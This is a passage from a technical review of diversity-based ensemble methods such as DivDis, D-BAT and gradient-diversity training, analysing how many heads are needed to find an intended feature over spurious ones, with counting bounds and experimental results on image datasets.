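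Teney and colleagues warn that the number of models also sets what they call the granularity of the solutions. With too few models, one of them may rely on several entangled features, some reliable and some not. The DivDis loss allows this too. Suppose there are four cues, a, b, c and d, but only two heads. One head could use d, and the other could take a majority vote among a, b and c. Both heads fit the training labels, and their predictions are independent on balanced data. If the designers intend c, the vote is right on 75% of those data, so it does better than a proxy but is still not the intended rule.

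With too many heads, several may each learn a different part of a reliable rule. For example, one head might recognize a cow by its horns, another by its legs and a third by its muzzle. The head that relies on legs would fail on a cow in tall grass, but a head that used all three parts would not. This risk applies mainly to the gradient penalty, since horns and legs occupy different pixels. DivDis would penalize these three heads heavily because they would nearly always agree on unlabeled photos of whole animals.

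In DivDis, surplus heads tend to learn mixtures of the same features. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on their two-dimensional problem, which has the same layout as the square in the previous section. The horizontal and vertical boundaries through the centre are the only two that fit the labels and are independent of each other. The 20 learned boundaries spread across the whole range between these two, including the diagonal. The heads still covered both features, but most of them were mixtures of the two.

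Teney and colleagues suggest handling granularity differently, by having the heads learn elementary rules and the selection stage look for the best combination. This would reassemble a rule that training had split among several heads, but the selection stage would have to compare combinations as well as single heads.

### The growing number of pairs

Both methods compare every pair of heads, so K heads require K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Two heads require 1 comparison, four require 6, 20 require 190 and 64 require 2,016.

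Training many heads at once usually takes little computation. Lee and colleagues estimate that a DivDis step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, because the network processes an unlabeled batch as well as a labeled one. The heads themselves add little time. Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 small classifiers at once on a laptop, using the same batch for all of them.

Memory use becomes a problem when there are many classes. The code that Lee and colleagues published stores one number for every input, every ordered pair of heads and every pair of classes. For 256 inputs and 64 heads, that is about 4 million numbers with two classes and about a trillion with 1,000 classes. More efficient code could avoid some of this memory use.

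A less visible effect concerns the weight of the diversity term. Benoit and colleagues write the loss as the sum of the heads' label losses plus α times the average penalty over all pairs. Each head then feels a diversity pressure of

(2α / K) × (its average penalty with the other heads).

If the loss averages the penalties, going from 2 to 64 heads without changing the penalty weight α makes the pressure on each head to differ from the others 32 times weaker relative to the head's own label loss. If the loss adds up the penalties, as in the formula of Lee and colleagues, the pressure becomes 63 times stronger for the same average penalty. An experiment that changes only the number of heads K therefore also changes this pressure, so a fair comparison has to retune α for each K.

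### Diversity without new features

Joint training can hurt the accuracy of ordinary ensembles, which average their members' predictions. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks together to minimize the error of their average prediction. Five ResNet-18 networks trained this way reached 62.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.1% for five trained separately.

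This happens because errors can cancel out. Suppose the correct value is 10 and two networks predict 4 and 16. Their average is correct, so the joint loss is 0, although each network has a squared error of 36. The two networks look very diverse, but neither has learned anything that the other has not. When Jeffares and colleagues subtracted each network's constant offset in several regression tasks, about half of the apparent diversity typically disappeared.

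This failure does not carry over directly to DivDis or to the gradient method, because both give every head its own label loss. A head that predicts 4 would therefore incur the full error of 36, whatever the other heads predicted. Jeffares and colleagues also put methods with individual losses and a separate diversity term in a different category from joint training.

They also prove that if diversity is weighted more heavily than in the joint objective, the loss has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering it by making the networks more different. The dot product of two gradients also has no lower bound. Mutual information avoids this problem because it is never negative, so Lee and colleagues could use a λ₁ of 10 in most experiments and 1,000 in one.

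A related problem can arise on the unlabeled data, where no label loss constrains the heads. A large network could copy the simplest feature but reverse its answer on a memorized half of the unlabeled inputs, which would make its mutual information with the original head 0. Designers could detect this by measuring the heads' independence again on fresh unlabeled inputs, where the memorized reversals would be missing. This check would not detect a parity head, which stays independent on new data.

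Diversity terms have had less success outside image classification. Yunis tried several on language models, and they did not appear to help. He believes they lack a way to isolate structured subsets of the data. When he restricted the comparison to difficult examples, the models either found the same solutions as ordinary random ensembles or picked up spurious correlations. In the image experiments, researchers supplied that structure with unlabeled images in which the cues vary separately.

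### What a shared backbone leaves out

When heads share a backbone, each extra head adds very few parameters. On the collages, each additional DivDis head has 34 parameters, while each separate network in the gradient method has 3,394. But a head can use only what the backbone's output contains, so if that output has no information about the photograph, adding more heads will not help.

Heads trained on a fixed backbone with labels alone can also become alike, much as separately trained copies of a network do. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which works with satellite images, counters this by adding a term that rewards disagreement between heads on unfamiliar inputs. Such a term can spread the heads over the features a frozen backbone already has, but it cannot add new ones.

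DivDis avoids part of this limit because it trains the backbone along with the heads. The mutual-information term also updates the backbone's weights, which can push the backbone to learn a feature that no head has used yet.

Lee and colleagues did not see this benefit when they gave the gradient method's networks a shared backbone. With 16 or 32 heads, the method learned the digit almost perfectly but stayed at chance on the other three cues. This may be because a backbone can encode the same digit in several hidden units, so the heads can read different units and have a dot product of 0 even though they all depend on the digit.

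In their experiments on ordinary photographs, Teney and colleagues kept the backbone frozen. For one data set, they first fine-tuned it with standard training on the same labels, which may have weakened features that the labels did not require. The backbone averaged each feature over the whole image before passing it to the heads, so the penalty could push heads towards different features but not different regions of the photo. Teney and colleagues call the dividing line between backbone and heads somewhat arbitrary, and chose it mainly to save computation.

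A restrictive backbone can also reduce the number of heads needed, because it excludes useless rules, although it excludes useful ones too. For example, if a frozen backbone represents cues a, b and c separately, a linear head can read any one of them but cannot compute their parity. The restriction helps only if the backbone already represents the intended feature in a form that a linear head can read.

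## How many heads counting arguments require

A backbone that excludes useless rules can reduce the number of heads needed, but the size of the reduction depends on how many rules the heads could otherwise learn. Estimates from counting these rules range from more heads than anyone could train to one head per feature, because they rest on different assumptions about which rules a head is likely to learn.

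### When any labels are possible

Suppose a network can fit the training labels and still give any combination of labels to n new inputs. Benoit and colleagues note that with q classes, there are qⁿ ways to label the new inputs. For two classes and 100 photos, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If any of these labelings could be the intended one, an ensemble needs a head for every labeling to be certain of containing it.

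Making the heads disagree does not solve this problem. Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues states that, for two classes and n new inputs, there is a set of 2n − 1 heads in which any two heads agree on at most half of the inputs and no head is right about more than half of them. All of these heads can also fit the training labels perfectly. With 100 new photos, a designer could therefore use oracle selection to pick the best of 199 very diverse heads and still do no better than chance.

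With four new photos, the set contains seven heads:

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended labels | cow | cow | camel | camel | 4 |
| Head 1 | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| Head 2 | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| Head 3 | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| Head 4 | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| Head 5 | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
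| Head 6 | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |
| Head 7 | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |

The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. If +1 means "cow" and −1 means "camel", each row of an n × n grid is a labeling of n photos. Adding the opposite of every row gives 2n labelings. Any two agree on half of the photos, or on none if they are opposites. Reversing all the signs in a column changes both labels in every pair, so it does not affect how often two rows agree, and one can reverse columns until one row equals the intended labeling. Removing that row leaves 2n − 1 heads. One is wrong on every photo, and the others are right on exactly half of the photos.

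DivDis would penalize some of these heads. Its class-share penalty applies to heads 1 and 4, each of which gives every photo the same label, and its mutual-information term penalizes opposites such as heads 2 and 5. But heads 2, 3 and 7 together avoid both penalties, and none of them gets more than two photos right. If the intended labels are balanced, the same construction gives n − 1 such heads for any n for which an n × n Hadamard matrix exists, so DivDis's loss roughly halves the number of heads in the example but doesn't rule it out.

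Benoit and colleagues state the two-class result for any n, but the construction requires a Hadamard matrix with n rows. Such matrices exist only for n = 1, n = 2 and multiples of 4 (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026, *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*). With three photos, the formula gives five heads, but only three are possible. At most four labelings of three photos can differ from one another in at least two places, and one of those must be the intended labeling.

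This correction changes the number of heads but not the conclusion. With 102 photos, for example, a standard limit from coding theory allows 103 such heads instead of 203. Nobody has proved that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4, but Egan and colleagues report that one is known for every multiple of 4 below 2,000. The smallest unsolved case is 2,396. A Hadamard matrix always exists when n is a power of 2, so the example can be arbitrarily large.

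For more than two classes, Benoit and colleagues require the number of classes q to be prime and the number of inputs n to be a power of q. There are then qn − 1 heads, each right on at most 1/q of the inputs, and any two of them agree on at most 1/q of the inputs. With three classes and 81 photos, this gives 242 heads that are each right on at most a third of the photos.

Proposition 2 shows that such a set exists, but it doesn't show that training is likely to find it. If 199 heads labeled 100 photos by tossing coins, the best of them would typically get 63 or 64 right. That score would be luck, and the same head would get only about half of new photos right. An oracle score on a small test set can therefore rise with K even if the extra heads have learned nothing.

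### Coverage within a given error

Designers rarely need a head that matches the intended labels on every input. Suppose they accept a head that is wrong about at most 10 of 100 photos. Each head then covers its own labeling and every other labeling that differs from it in 10 places or fewer. Together, the heads must cover all 2ⁿ labelings, so if e is the number of errors the designers accept,

K ≥ 2ⁿ / ( C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, e) ),

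where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For n = 100 and e = 10, the sum is about 1.94 × 10¹³. Dividing 1.27 × 10³⁰ by this gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ heads. This is a minimum, because it assumes that no labeling is covered twice.

The minimum falls quickly as the designers accept more errors, but it is still large for any head that would be useful:

| Errors accepted on 100 photos | Minimum number of heads |
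|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 1.8 billion |
| 30 | 25,500 |
| 40 | 36 |
| 50 | 2 |

In the last row, any head and its exact opposite are enough, since one of them must be right at least half the time.

Under these assumptions, even perfect diversity improves very little on random labeling. A head that labels the photos at random has a chance of about 1 in 6.5 × 10¹⁶ of making 10 errors or fewer, so three times that many random heads would have a 95% chance of including a suitable one. Arranging the heads as evenly as possible could guarantee a suitable head, but it would reduce the number needed by at most a factor of about three.

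More unlabeled data makes the guarantee harder to reach. At a 10% error rate, the minimum number of heads doubles with roughly every two extra photos, and for 1,000 photos it is more than 10¹⁵⁹. This is because the label of one photo here carries no information about the label of any other, so each new photo adds another free choice of label instead of helping to separate the animal from the background.

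### Rules built from a few cues

The numbers are much smaller if a head's answer can depend only on a few binary cues. Two photos with the same cues must then get the same label. As in the earlier example with m cues, a rule that fits the training labels is free only on the 2ᵐ − 2 patterns that mix 0s and 1s, so 2^(2ᵐ − 2) rules fit, however many photos there are. An ensemble that must contain every such rule needs one head for each:

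| Cues | Mixed patterns | Rules that fit | Minimum heads if one mixed pattern may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 | 1,093 |

The last column applies the covering formula to patterns instead of photos. With four cues, each head covers its own rule and the 14 rules that differ from it on one pattern, so at least 16,384 / 15 heads are needed. Accepting an error on one of the 14 patterns therefore reduces the number of heads about fifteenfold.

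Each extra cue squares the number of rules and then multiplies it by four. Restricting the heads to simple combinations of cues slows this growth, but not by much at first. With three cues, 33 of the 64 rules need only one linear boundary, so a linear head could still learn any of them if the backbone represents the cues. These 33 rules include the three single cues, "a and b", "a or b", and the reversal rule that causes trouble for D-BAT.

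These totals are necessary only if the intended rule could be any combination of the cues. If the designers know it is a single cue, only m of the rules matter, and the useful question is how likely each head is to learn one of them.

### Training again and again

Suppose that each training run has the same probability p of finding the intended feature, independently of the others. The chance that K runs all miss it is (1 − p)ᴷ. To keep this below δ, the designers need

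K ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 29 runs are enough if p is 10%, 299 if p is 1%, and 2,995 if p is 0.1%.

This calculation depends on how often training finds the other rules that fit the data, not on how many of them there are. A single proxy can make p tiny if training nearly always finds it. If p is 0, no number of runs is enough. The slab experiments of Shah and colleagues suggest that p can be very small for ordinary training when one feature is simpler than the rest, because every network they trained in that setting used the simple feature.

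Showing that p is small takes many runs. If ten runs all miss the intended feature, p could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If 299 runs all miss it, the upper limit falls to 1%. A handful of random seeds that all learn the same proxy is therefore weak evidence about what a few hundred seeds would do.

The count also depends on the assumption that runs are independent. Copies that share an architecture, a pretrained backbone and an order of training examples may all miss the same feature for the same reason. The number of heads required depends on the chance that a run succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, and this chance falls with every failure if the runs share a weakness.

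In this model, the number of runs can grow exponentially with the intended feature's rank. Suppose, for illustration, that a run learns the simplest feature 90% of the time and that each later feature is ten times less likely than the last. The features at ranks 2, 3 and 4 then have probabilities of 9%, 0.9% and 0.09%, and a 95% chance of learning them at least once takes 32, 332 and 3,328 runs respectively. A method that never learns the same feature twice would avoid nearly all of these runs.

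### Searching in order

An ideal search tries features in order from simple to complex, so K, the number of heads, only has to equal the intended feature's rank in that order. For this to work, the method must detect when a feature is already in use and exclude all the reversals, parities and other combinations that also fit the labels.

Suppose each new head takes up the next feature half of the time and otherwise adds nothing new. Reaching a feature of rank 10 then takes 20 heads on average, and 28 heads for 95% confidence. The average number of heads still grows in proportion to the rank, so occasional wasted heads matter much less than if heads stopped taking up features in order of rank.

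The four-picture collage shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose the intended feature is the photograph, which has rank 4, and there are 100 unlabeled collages:

| What the designers assume | Heads needed |
|---|---|
| The 100 labels could be anything, and 10 errors are acceptable | at least 6.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| The intended rule could be any combination of the four cues | 16,384 |
| Each independent run has a 1% chance of learning the photograph | 299 for 95% confidence |
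| Each new head learns the next cue in order | 4 |

Every row uses the same task. Only the first two rows follow from the set-up of the task alone, because the 1% figure is invented and no experiment has established that any method searches in perfect order.

### Why the worst case does not describe trained networks

The largest numbers above come from treating every labeling as equally possible. Networks give similar labels to similar inputs, which rules out nearly all of these labelings.

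Using a simple learner can greatly reduce the number of possible labelings. Lee et al. and Benoit et al. tested their methods on a square, where a linear head can only draw a straight boundary through the centre. Suppose 100 unlabeled points are spread evenly over the four quarters. The training labels confine the boundary to the two quarters without labels, which contain 50 of the points. As the boundary turns from horizontal to vertical, it passes these points one at a time, so it can produce only 51 labelings.

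Neighbouring labelings in this sequence differ by one label, so a head that matches the middle one of 21 consecutive labelings is within 10 errors of each of them. Three heads are therefore enough to cover all 51. With the same number of inputs and the same number of accepted errors as before, the designers need 3 heads instead of 6.5 × 10¹⁶.

Linear heads that read more features can produce more labelings, but still far from all of them. By a standard result in geometry, a linear head that reads 16 features can produce at most about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ labelings of 100 inputs. For large data sets, this maximum grows roughly as the 16th power of the number of inputs, far slower than exponentially.

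Deep networks have no such simple count, but experiments show that diverse heads do not label new inputs at random. When Benoit and colleagues ran their agreement test on Waterbirds, fresh networks trained on labels from DivDis agreed on 91% of the images, compared with 55% when the labels outside the training set were random. Fully connected networks and vision transformers also learned the heads' rules consistently on small photographs, with 85% to 90% agreement.

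These figures were higher than those for the intended labels, on which the fully connected networks agreed 80% of the time and the transformers 76%. The heads had apparently learned rules that were easier for the networks than the intended one. Their accuracy on the intended task was only 56% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bias can therefore narrow an astronomical number of labelings to a manageable number of likely ones that does not include the intended labeling. Benoit and colleagues cite earlier work that found many labelings of the same photographs that networks learn consistently but that do not match human categories. Because networks prefer these easily learned rules, random labelings are irrelevant, but each of the rules is a possible proxy that a head may learn before the intended feature.

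Benoit and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Proposition 2. In most published experiments, two heads are enough to find a good rule, although the data sets contain far more than two inputs. Disagreement alone can't explain this success, so the heads must also have a bias towards rules that generalize as the designers want.

### The labels needed to choose a head

By the bound of Lee and colleagues, the cost of choosing the best head grows only with the logarithm of K. They derive it from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random samples is likely to be from its true value. With m random labels, the chance that one head's measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 is at most

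2 exp(−mΔ²/2).

The chance that this happens to at least one of K heads is at most K times as large. If it happens to none of them, a head whose true error rate is at least Δ above the best head's cannot have a lower measured error rate than the best head. Setting 2K exp(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula introduced earlier. For Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 220 labels with 2 heads and 390 with 64, and each doubling of K adds about 35 labels. Δ matters far more than K, because halving Δ quadruples the number of labels needed. For Δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,500 labels with 2 heads and 6,300 with 64.

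Near-copies of the best head need not increase the number of labels needed, because the same argument works if Δ is the loss of accuracy that the designers are willing to accept. With about 390 labels, they can be 95% sure of choosing, from 64 heads, one whose error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best head's.

The bound covers the worst case, and choosing a head can take fewer labels in practice. On MNIST-CIFAR images with two heads, Lee and colleagues found that labels for 32 randomly chosen images were enough to choose the better head. If that head is right 75% of the time and the other 50%, the formula gives about 140 labels.

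Choosing which inputs to label can reduce the number of labels needed much further. Suppose one of 64 heads is always right, and there is always an input on which the remaining heads split evenly. Each label then rules out half of them, so six labels are enough. The selection rule of Lee and colleagues ranks such inputs highest, because an even split produces the most disagreeing pairs. But the rule chooses all the inputs at once, so with many heads, they may all split the ensemble in the same way. Labeling several cows on sand would then reveal little more than labeling one.

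Halving also shows that an ensemble covering every possible rule would save no labels. With four cues, finding the right rule among all 16,384 would take 14 labels, but the designers could use those 14 labels on one example of each mixed pattern and do without the heads. With 100 photos and no restriction on the rules, finding the right labeling among all 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 labels, one for every photo. A diverse ensemble saves labels only if a small number of heads includes one with a good rule.

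In Lee and colleagues' experiments with a single proxy, DivDis with two heads and 4 labels from the new conditions did better than two methods that trained on 128 such labels. The experiments used versions of Waterbirds and a face-photo dataset in which the proxy matched every training label.

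## What happened in experiments when heads were added

A data set with one proxy cannot show how the number of heads should grow with the number of proxies. The four-picture collages of Teney and colleagues come closer to showing this because they contain four cues of different difficulty, any of which can be the intended feature.

### Four cues in one image

Each collage combines a handwritten 0 or 1, a house number 0 or 1, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. All four pictures are grey and 8 by 8 pixels. In the 51,200 training collages, every picture matches the label. Teney and colleagues made four test sets of 10,240 collages. In each set, a different picture matches the label and the other three are random. A network that uses only the handwritten digit therefore scores almost 100% on the digit test and about 50% on the others. With these four sets, the same trained networks can be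 tested on four intended features.

The highest accuracy a network can reach differs between the cues. When only one picture predicted the label during training, the same small network reached 99.7% with the digit but 68.7% with the photograph. A score of 60% is therefore poor for the digit and fairly good for the photograph. To compare the cues, one can calculate how much of the possible gain over guessing a network achieves:

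share = (accuracy − 50%) / (ceiling − 50%).

For a network with 55.8% accuracy on the photograph, this share is 5.8 / 18.7, or 31%. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection, averaged over five runs, with the share in parentheses.

| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary | 99.7% (100%) | 50.0% (0%) | 51.2% (4%) | 50.1% (1%) |
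| 8 diverse | 97.3% (95%) | 82.1% (81%) | 59.6% (35%) | 55.8% (31%) |
| 16 diverse | 96.6% (94%) | 72.1% (56%) | 64.6% (53%) | 58.4% (45%) |
| 32 diverse | 95.6% (92%) | 81.8% (80%) | 69.2% (70%) | 61.1% (59%) |
| 64 diverse | 95.5% (92%) | 80.9% (78%) | 70.7% (76%) | 60.8% (58%) |
| 96 diverse | 95.8% (92%) | 84.7% (87%) | 71.7% (79%) | 61.7% (63%) |

The 32 ordinary networks differed only in their random seeds, and all of them used the digit. With three standard penalties meant to improve generalization, accuracy on the other cues stayed at chance. With dropout on the input pixels, the best of 32 networks reached between 53% and 55% accuracy on those cues.

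Training the networks to have different gradients made a large difference, and larger collections did better on the two hardest cues. Most of the improvement had occurred by 32 networks. Between 32 and 96, accuracy on the photograph rose by only 0.6 percentage points, while the standard deviation across repeated runs was about 1 point. Teney and colleagues say that more than 64 networks seem beneficial, but their figures for the photograph hardly support this. They attribute the fall in accuracy on the house number at 16 networks to noise, which is plausible because the standard deviation there was about 10 points.

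These results come closest to measuring K against rank. The smallest tested collection that achieved half of the possible gain had 8 networks for the house number, 16 for the clothing and 32 for the photograph. These sizes double with each rank, but they are weak evidence that K does. Eight was the smallest collection tested, so fewer networks might have been enough for the house number, and the tested sizes are too far apart to distinguish doubling from slower growth. The networks clearly did not search the cues in perfect order, since four would then have been enough for the photograph. Even 96 networks achieved less than two-thirds of the possible gain for the photograph.

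More networks used the clothing than the house number, even though the house number was easier. But at every collection size, the best house-number network came closer to its ceiling than the best clothing network did. The number of networks that use a cue is therefore a poor guide to how well the best of them will learn it.

The low accuracy achievable from the photograph also makes the task harder than one with several equally predictive features. The photograph always matches the training label, but a network this small can't reliably recognize the vehicle in 64 grey pixels and has too few parameters to memorize 51,200 labels. A network that uses only the photograph must therefore fit the training labels much worse than one that uses the digit, so the classification loss pushes it back towards an easier cue. Some of the shortfall in accuracy on the photograph may come from this pressure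 and not from the number of simpler proxies.

### Better networks or more chances

Every figure in the table comes from oracle selection, so a larger collection has an advantage even if its typical network is no better. Part of that advantage is luck on the test set. If 8 networks guessed independently on 10,240 images, the best would score about 50.7% on average, and the best of 96 would score about 51.2%. Luck therefore accounts for roughly half a point of the 5.9-point gain on the photograph.

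Real differences between networks could explain much more. Suppose the networks' accuracy on the photograph follows a bell curve with a mean of 48% and a standard deviation of 5.5 points, however many networks there are. These two numbers are chosen to match the results for 8 and 96 networks.

| Networks | Expected best if the curve never changes | Measured best |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
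| 16 | 57.7% | 58.4% |
| 32 | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| 64 | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| 96 | 61.7% | 61.7% |

The match is close enough that the whole improvement could come from having more chances to find a good network. A bell curve is a crude model, because most networks probably don't use the photograph and a few do. But the results give no strong reason to think that training 96 networks together produces better individual networks than training 8. Designers still benefit from more chances if they can identify the best network, though each doubling of the number of networks helps less than the one before.

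Teney and colleagues used another data set to check whether the best network was just lucky. They trained 64 networks to recognize objects and animals in photographs, cartoons and sketches, and chose the one that did best on paintings. They then used it to detect horses and people in photographs from a different collection. On these images, which had played no part in the choice, its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best of 64 ordinary networks chosen in the same way.

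When the training was repeated with each of the four styles held out in turn, a typical ordinary network averaged 82.0% accuracy on the held-out style. The best of 64 ordinary networks averaged 82.9%, and the best of 64 diverse ones 84.2%. Choosing the best of 64 networks added 0.9 percentage points, and training for diversity added another 1.3.

### More networks on ordinary photographs

The number of networks mattered much less when the task was to recognize climbing and other activities in photographs, where the test images show the same activities in new places. Teney and colleagues trained small classifiers for this task on the output of a frozen ResNet-50.

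| Classifiers | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 ordinary | 62.0% | 64.9% |
| 8 diverse | 64.9% | 66.8% |
| 64 diverse | 64.4% | 67.1% |

Increasing the number of classifiers from 8 to 64 raised the best accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Training for diversity improved the average classifier about as much as the best one. The gap between average and best was 2.9 points for 64 ordinary classifiers and 2.7 for 64 diverse ones. If one diverse classifier had learned a feature that the rest missed, the gap should have been larger for the diverse set.

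Teney and colleagues think the average was higher because ordinary training finds the simplest rules, so almost any pressure to change leads to more complex ones, which happen to work better for these photographs. In support of this explanation, the best of 64 classifiers reached 67.0% with a penalty on the size of each classifier's gradients, which does not compare classifiers. Diversity itself may therefore have contributed little on these images. The researchers used accuracy on the test photographs to choose the weight of each penalty, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

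### DivDis on the collages

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the collages with two and four heads. They also ran their own version of the gradient method, which, unlike DivDis, does not use unlabeled collages.

| Method | K | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 2 | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis | 4 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient method, new version | 8 | 99.5% | 70.0% | 56.3% | 50.9% |
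| Gradient method, new version | 16 | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |

Going from two heads to four improved the score on every cue, by 8.6 points on the house number but only 1.9 on the photograph. On collages with twice the width and height, the same change raised the score from 63.9% to 73.0% on the house number and from 51.7% to 52.7% on the photograph.

With two heads, at least one head seems to have mixed several cues. In collages with independent pictures, a head that matches the digit 98.1% of the time can match the house number at most 51.9% of the time. The other head must then have produced both the 66.5% on the house number and the 62.5% on the clothing. This inference fails if the figures are averages over runs in which the heads learned different cues. One would expect such a mixture with four features and only two heads.

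Lee and colleagues conclude that the number of heads should match the number of features, and that four DivDis heads are competitive with up to 16 networks trained by the gradient method. The comparison holds for the house number and the clothing if one uses the original results for the gradient method, but not for the photograph, on which four DivDis heads achieved only 18% of the possible gain and did worse than 8 of the original networks. One head per feature was therefore not enough for the photograph, the feature of rank 4. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient method does better on the original collages when it has up to 96 networks.

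The results of the two versions of the gradient method also differ, sometimes by more than the effect of doubling K. With 16 networks, accuracy on the house number was 72.1% in the original version and 86.3% in the new one. On the photograph, the new version was close to chance with 8 networks and reached 60.8% with 16, while the original rose only from 55.8% to 58.4%. Comparing two neighbouring values of K can therefore be misleading. The only broad pattern common to both versions is that 16 networks learned more about the photograph than 8 did.

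### From two heads to five, and to 64

Benoit and colleagues got quite different results when they increased K from two to five. They used two datasets, fully correlated Waterbirds and Office-Home. Waterbirds was again scored on the worst combination of bird and background. In Office-Home, models learn 65 kinds of everyday object from product pictures and clip art, then have to recognize them in ordinary photographs.

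The researchers tested whether extra heads could make up for a less suitable pretrained network. For each method and data set, they took the network that had done second-best with two heads and increased the number of heads, K. The last column shows the best network's result with two heads. All figures are for the best head.

| Data set and method | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | Best network, K = 2 |
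|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

Adding heads never came close to closing the gap, which ranged from about 11 to 21 points. The largest improvement over two heads was 2.3 points, for DivDis on Waterbirds, where the standard deviation was between 6 and 10 points for two and three heads. DivDis declined slightly on Office-Home, but by more than the variation between runs.

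D-BAT's best score stayed at 57.1% as models were added, but it could not have fallen, because D-BAT never alters its earlier models. DivDis, by contrast, retrains all its heads for each K. The scores of the individual D-BAT models are more informative. On Waterbirds, an ordinary first model had a worst-group accuracy of 33.1%, the second reached 57.1%, and the third, fourth and fifth reached 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. The later models did worse than the second, as one might expect, since the loss does little to push a third model toward a new feature.

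On Office-Home, all five D-BAT models had accuracies between 60.8% and 62.6%. They may have got different photographs wrong, but none clearly improved on ordinary training. One possible reason is that Benoit and colleagues gave disagreement little weight in these experiments, trying only α = 0.0001 and α = 0.1.

When DivDis was tested on Waterbirds with up to 64 heads, using a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, the best head became worse as heads were added. Preliminary checks suggested that beyond about eight heads, training no longer reduced the diversity loss properly because the loss averages over all pairs of heads. D-BAT was not run with so many models because it would have required too much compute.

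This explanation is plausible because the penalty is averaged over all pairs of heads. With only two heads, the average penalty is 0.69 if they always agree. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, and one identical pair adds only 0.0003 to the average, so separating that pair would barely reduce the penalty. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead of averaging over all pairs.

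A larger weight on diversity might also help, because averaging makes the pressure on each head 32 times weaker with 64 heads than with two. Benoit and colleagues tried weights only up to 10 when tuning DivDis on Waterbirds. The decline at K = 64 is therefore a reason not to increase K alone, but it is weak evidence about what 64 well-trained heads could find.

Extra heads did not make up for unsuitable unlabeled data either. Benoit and colleagues varied both the number of heads, K, and the spurious ratio of the unlabeled data on the images that combine a digit with a car or truck. When the ratio was far from the one that suited a given method, adjusting K could not recover the lost accuracy.

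### The effect of architecture and pretraining

Changing the network had a far larger effect than adding a few heads. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, always with K = 2. The table shows six of them. Each cell gives the accuracy of ordinary training, then D-BAT's second model, then the better DivDis head.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, worst group | Office-Home |
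|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% / 15.0% / 25.0% | 10.4% / 9.5% / 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% / 36.1% / 49.4% | 25.2% / 27.1% / 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1% / 67.7% / 70.5% | 58.3% / 58.2% / 55.9% |
| Vision transformer, without labels (MAE) | 11.9% / 55.5% / 38.9% | 61.2% / 61.9% / 47.9% |
| Vision transformer, without labels (DINO) | 9.2% / 47.6% / 11.2% | 55.5% / 61.6% / 10.3% |
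| Vision transformer, with labels | 33.1% / 57.2% / 22.7% | 75.9% / 79.2% / 70.7% |

All the pretraining used the same ImageNet photographs. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods that learn from images without labels. MAE, for example, learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture.

Going from two heads to three, four or five never changed the best head's accuracy by more than 3 points. Changing the pretraining or the architecture had much larger effects on worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Pretraining a ResNet-50 with labels raised D-BAT's accuracy from 15.0% to 67.7%, and replacing that ResNet-50 with a vision transformer that had the same kind of pretraining lowered DivDis's accuracy from 70.5% to 22.7%.

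The best network depended on the dataset. The ResNet-50 pretrained with labels did best on Waterbirds with both methods, and the vision transformer pretrained with labels did best on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which network would do best, since the MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was not the best in any of the four comparisons. Designers may therefore have to test several networks for each new task, which requires labeled data from the new conditions.

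Diversity also helped more on Waterbirds than on Office-Home. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's second MAE transformer was 44 points better than the first, so the network could learn a much better rule once D-BAT pushed it away from relying on the background. On Office-Home, the second model was at most about 6 points better than ordinary training, and most of the variation came from the choice of network.

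Two heads on one network could do much better than five on another, possibly because pretraining affects the intended feature's rank. On one network, the shape of birds may be the next feature a second head learns, while on another even a fifth head may have easier ways to differ from the others. This is a guess, since these experiments did not measure rank.

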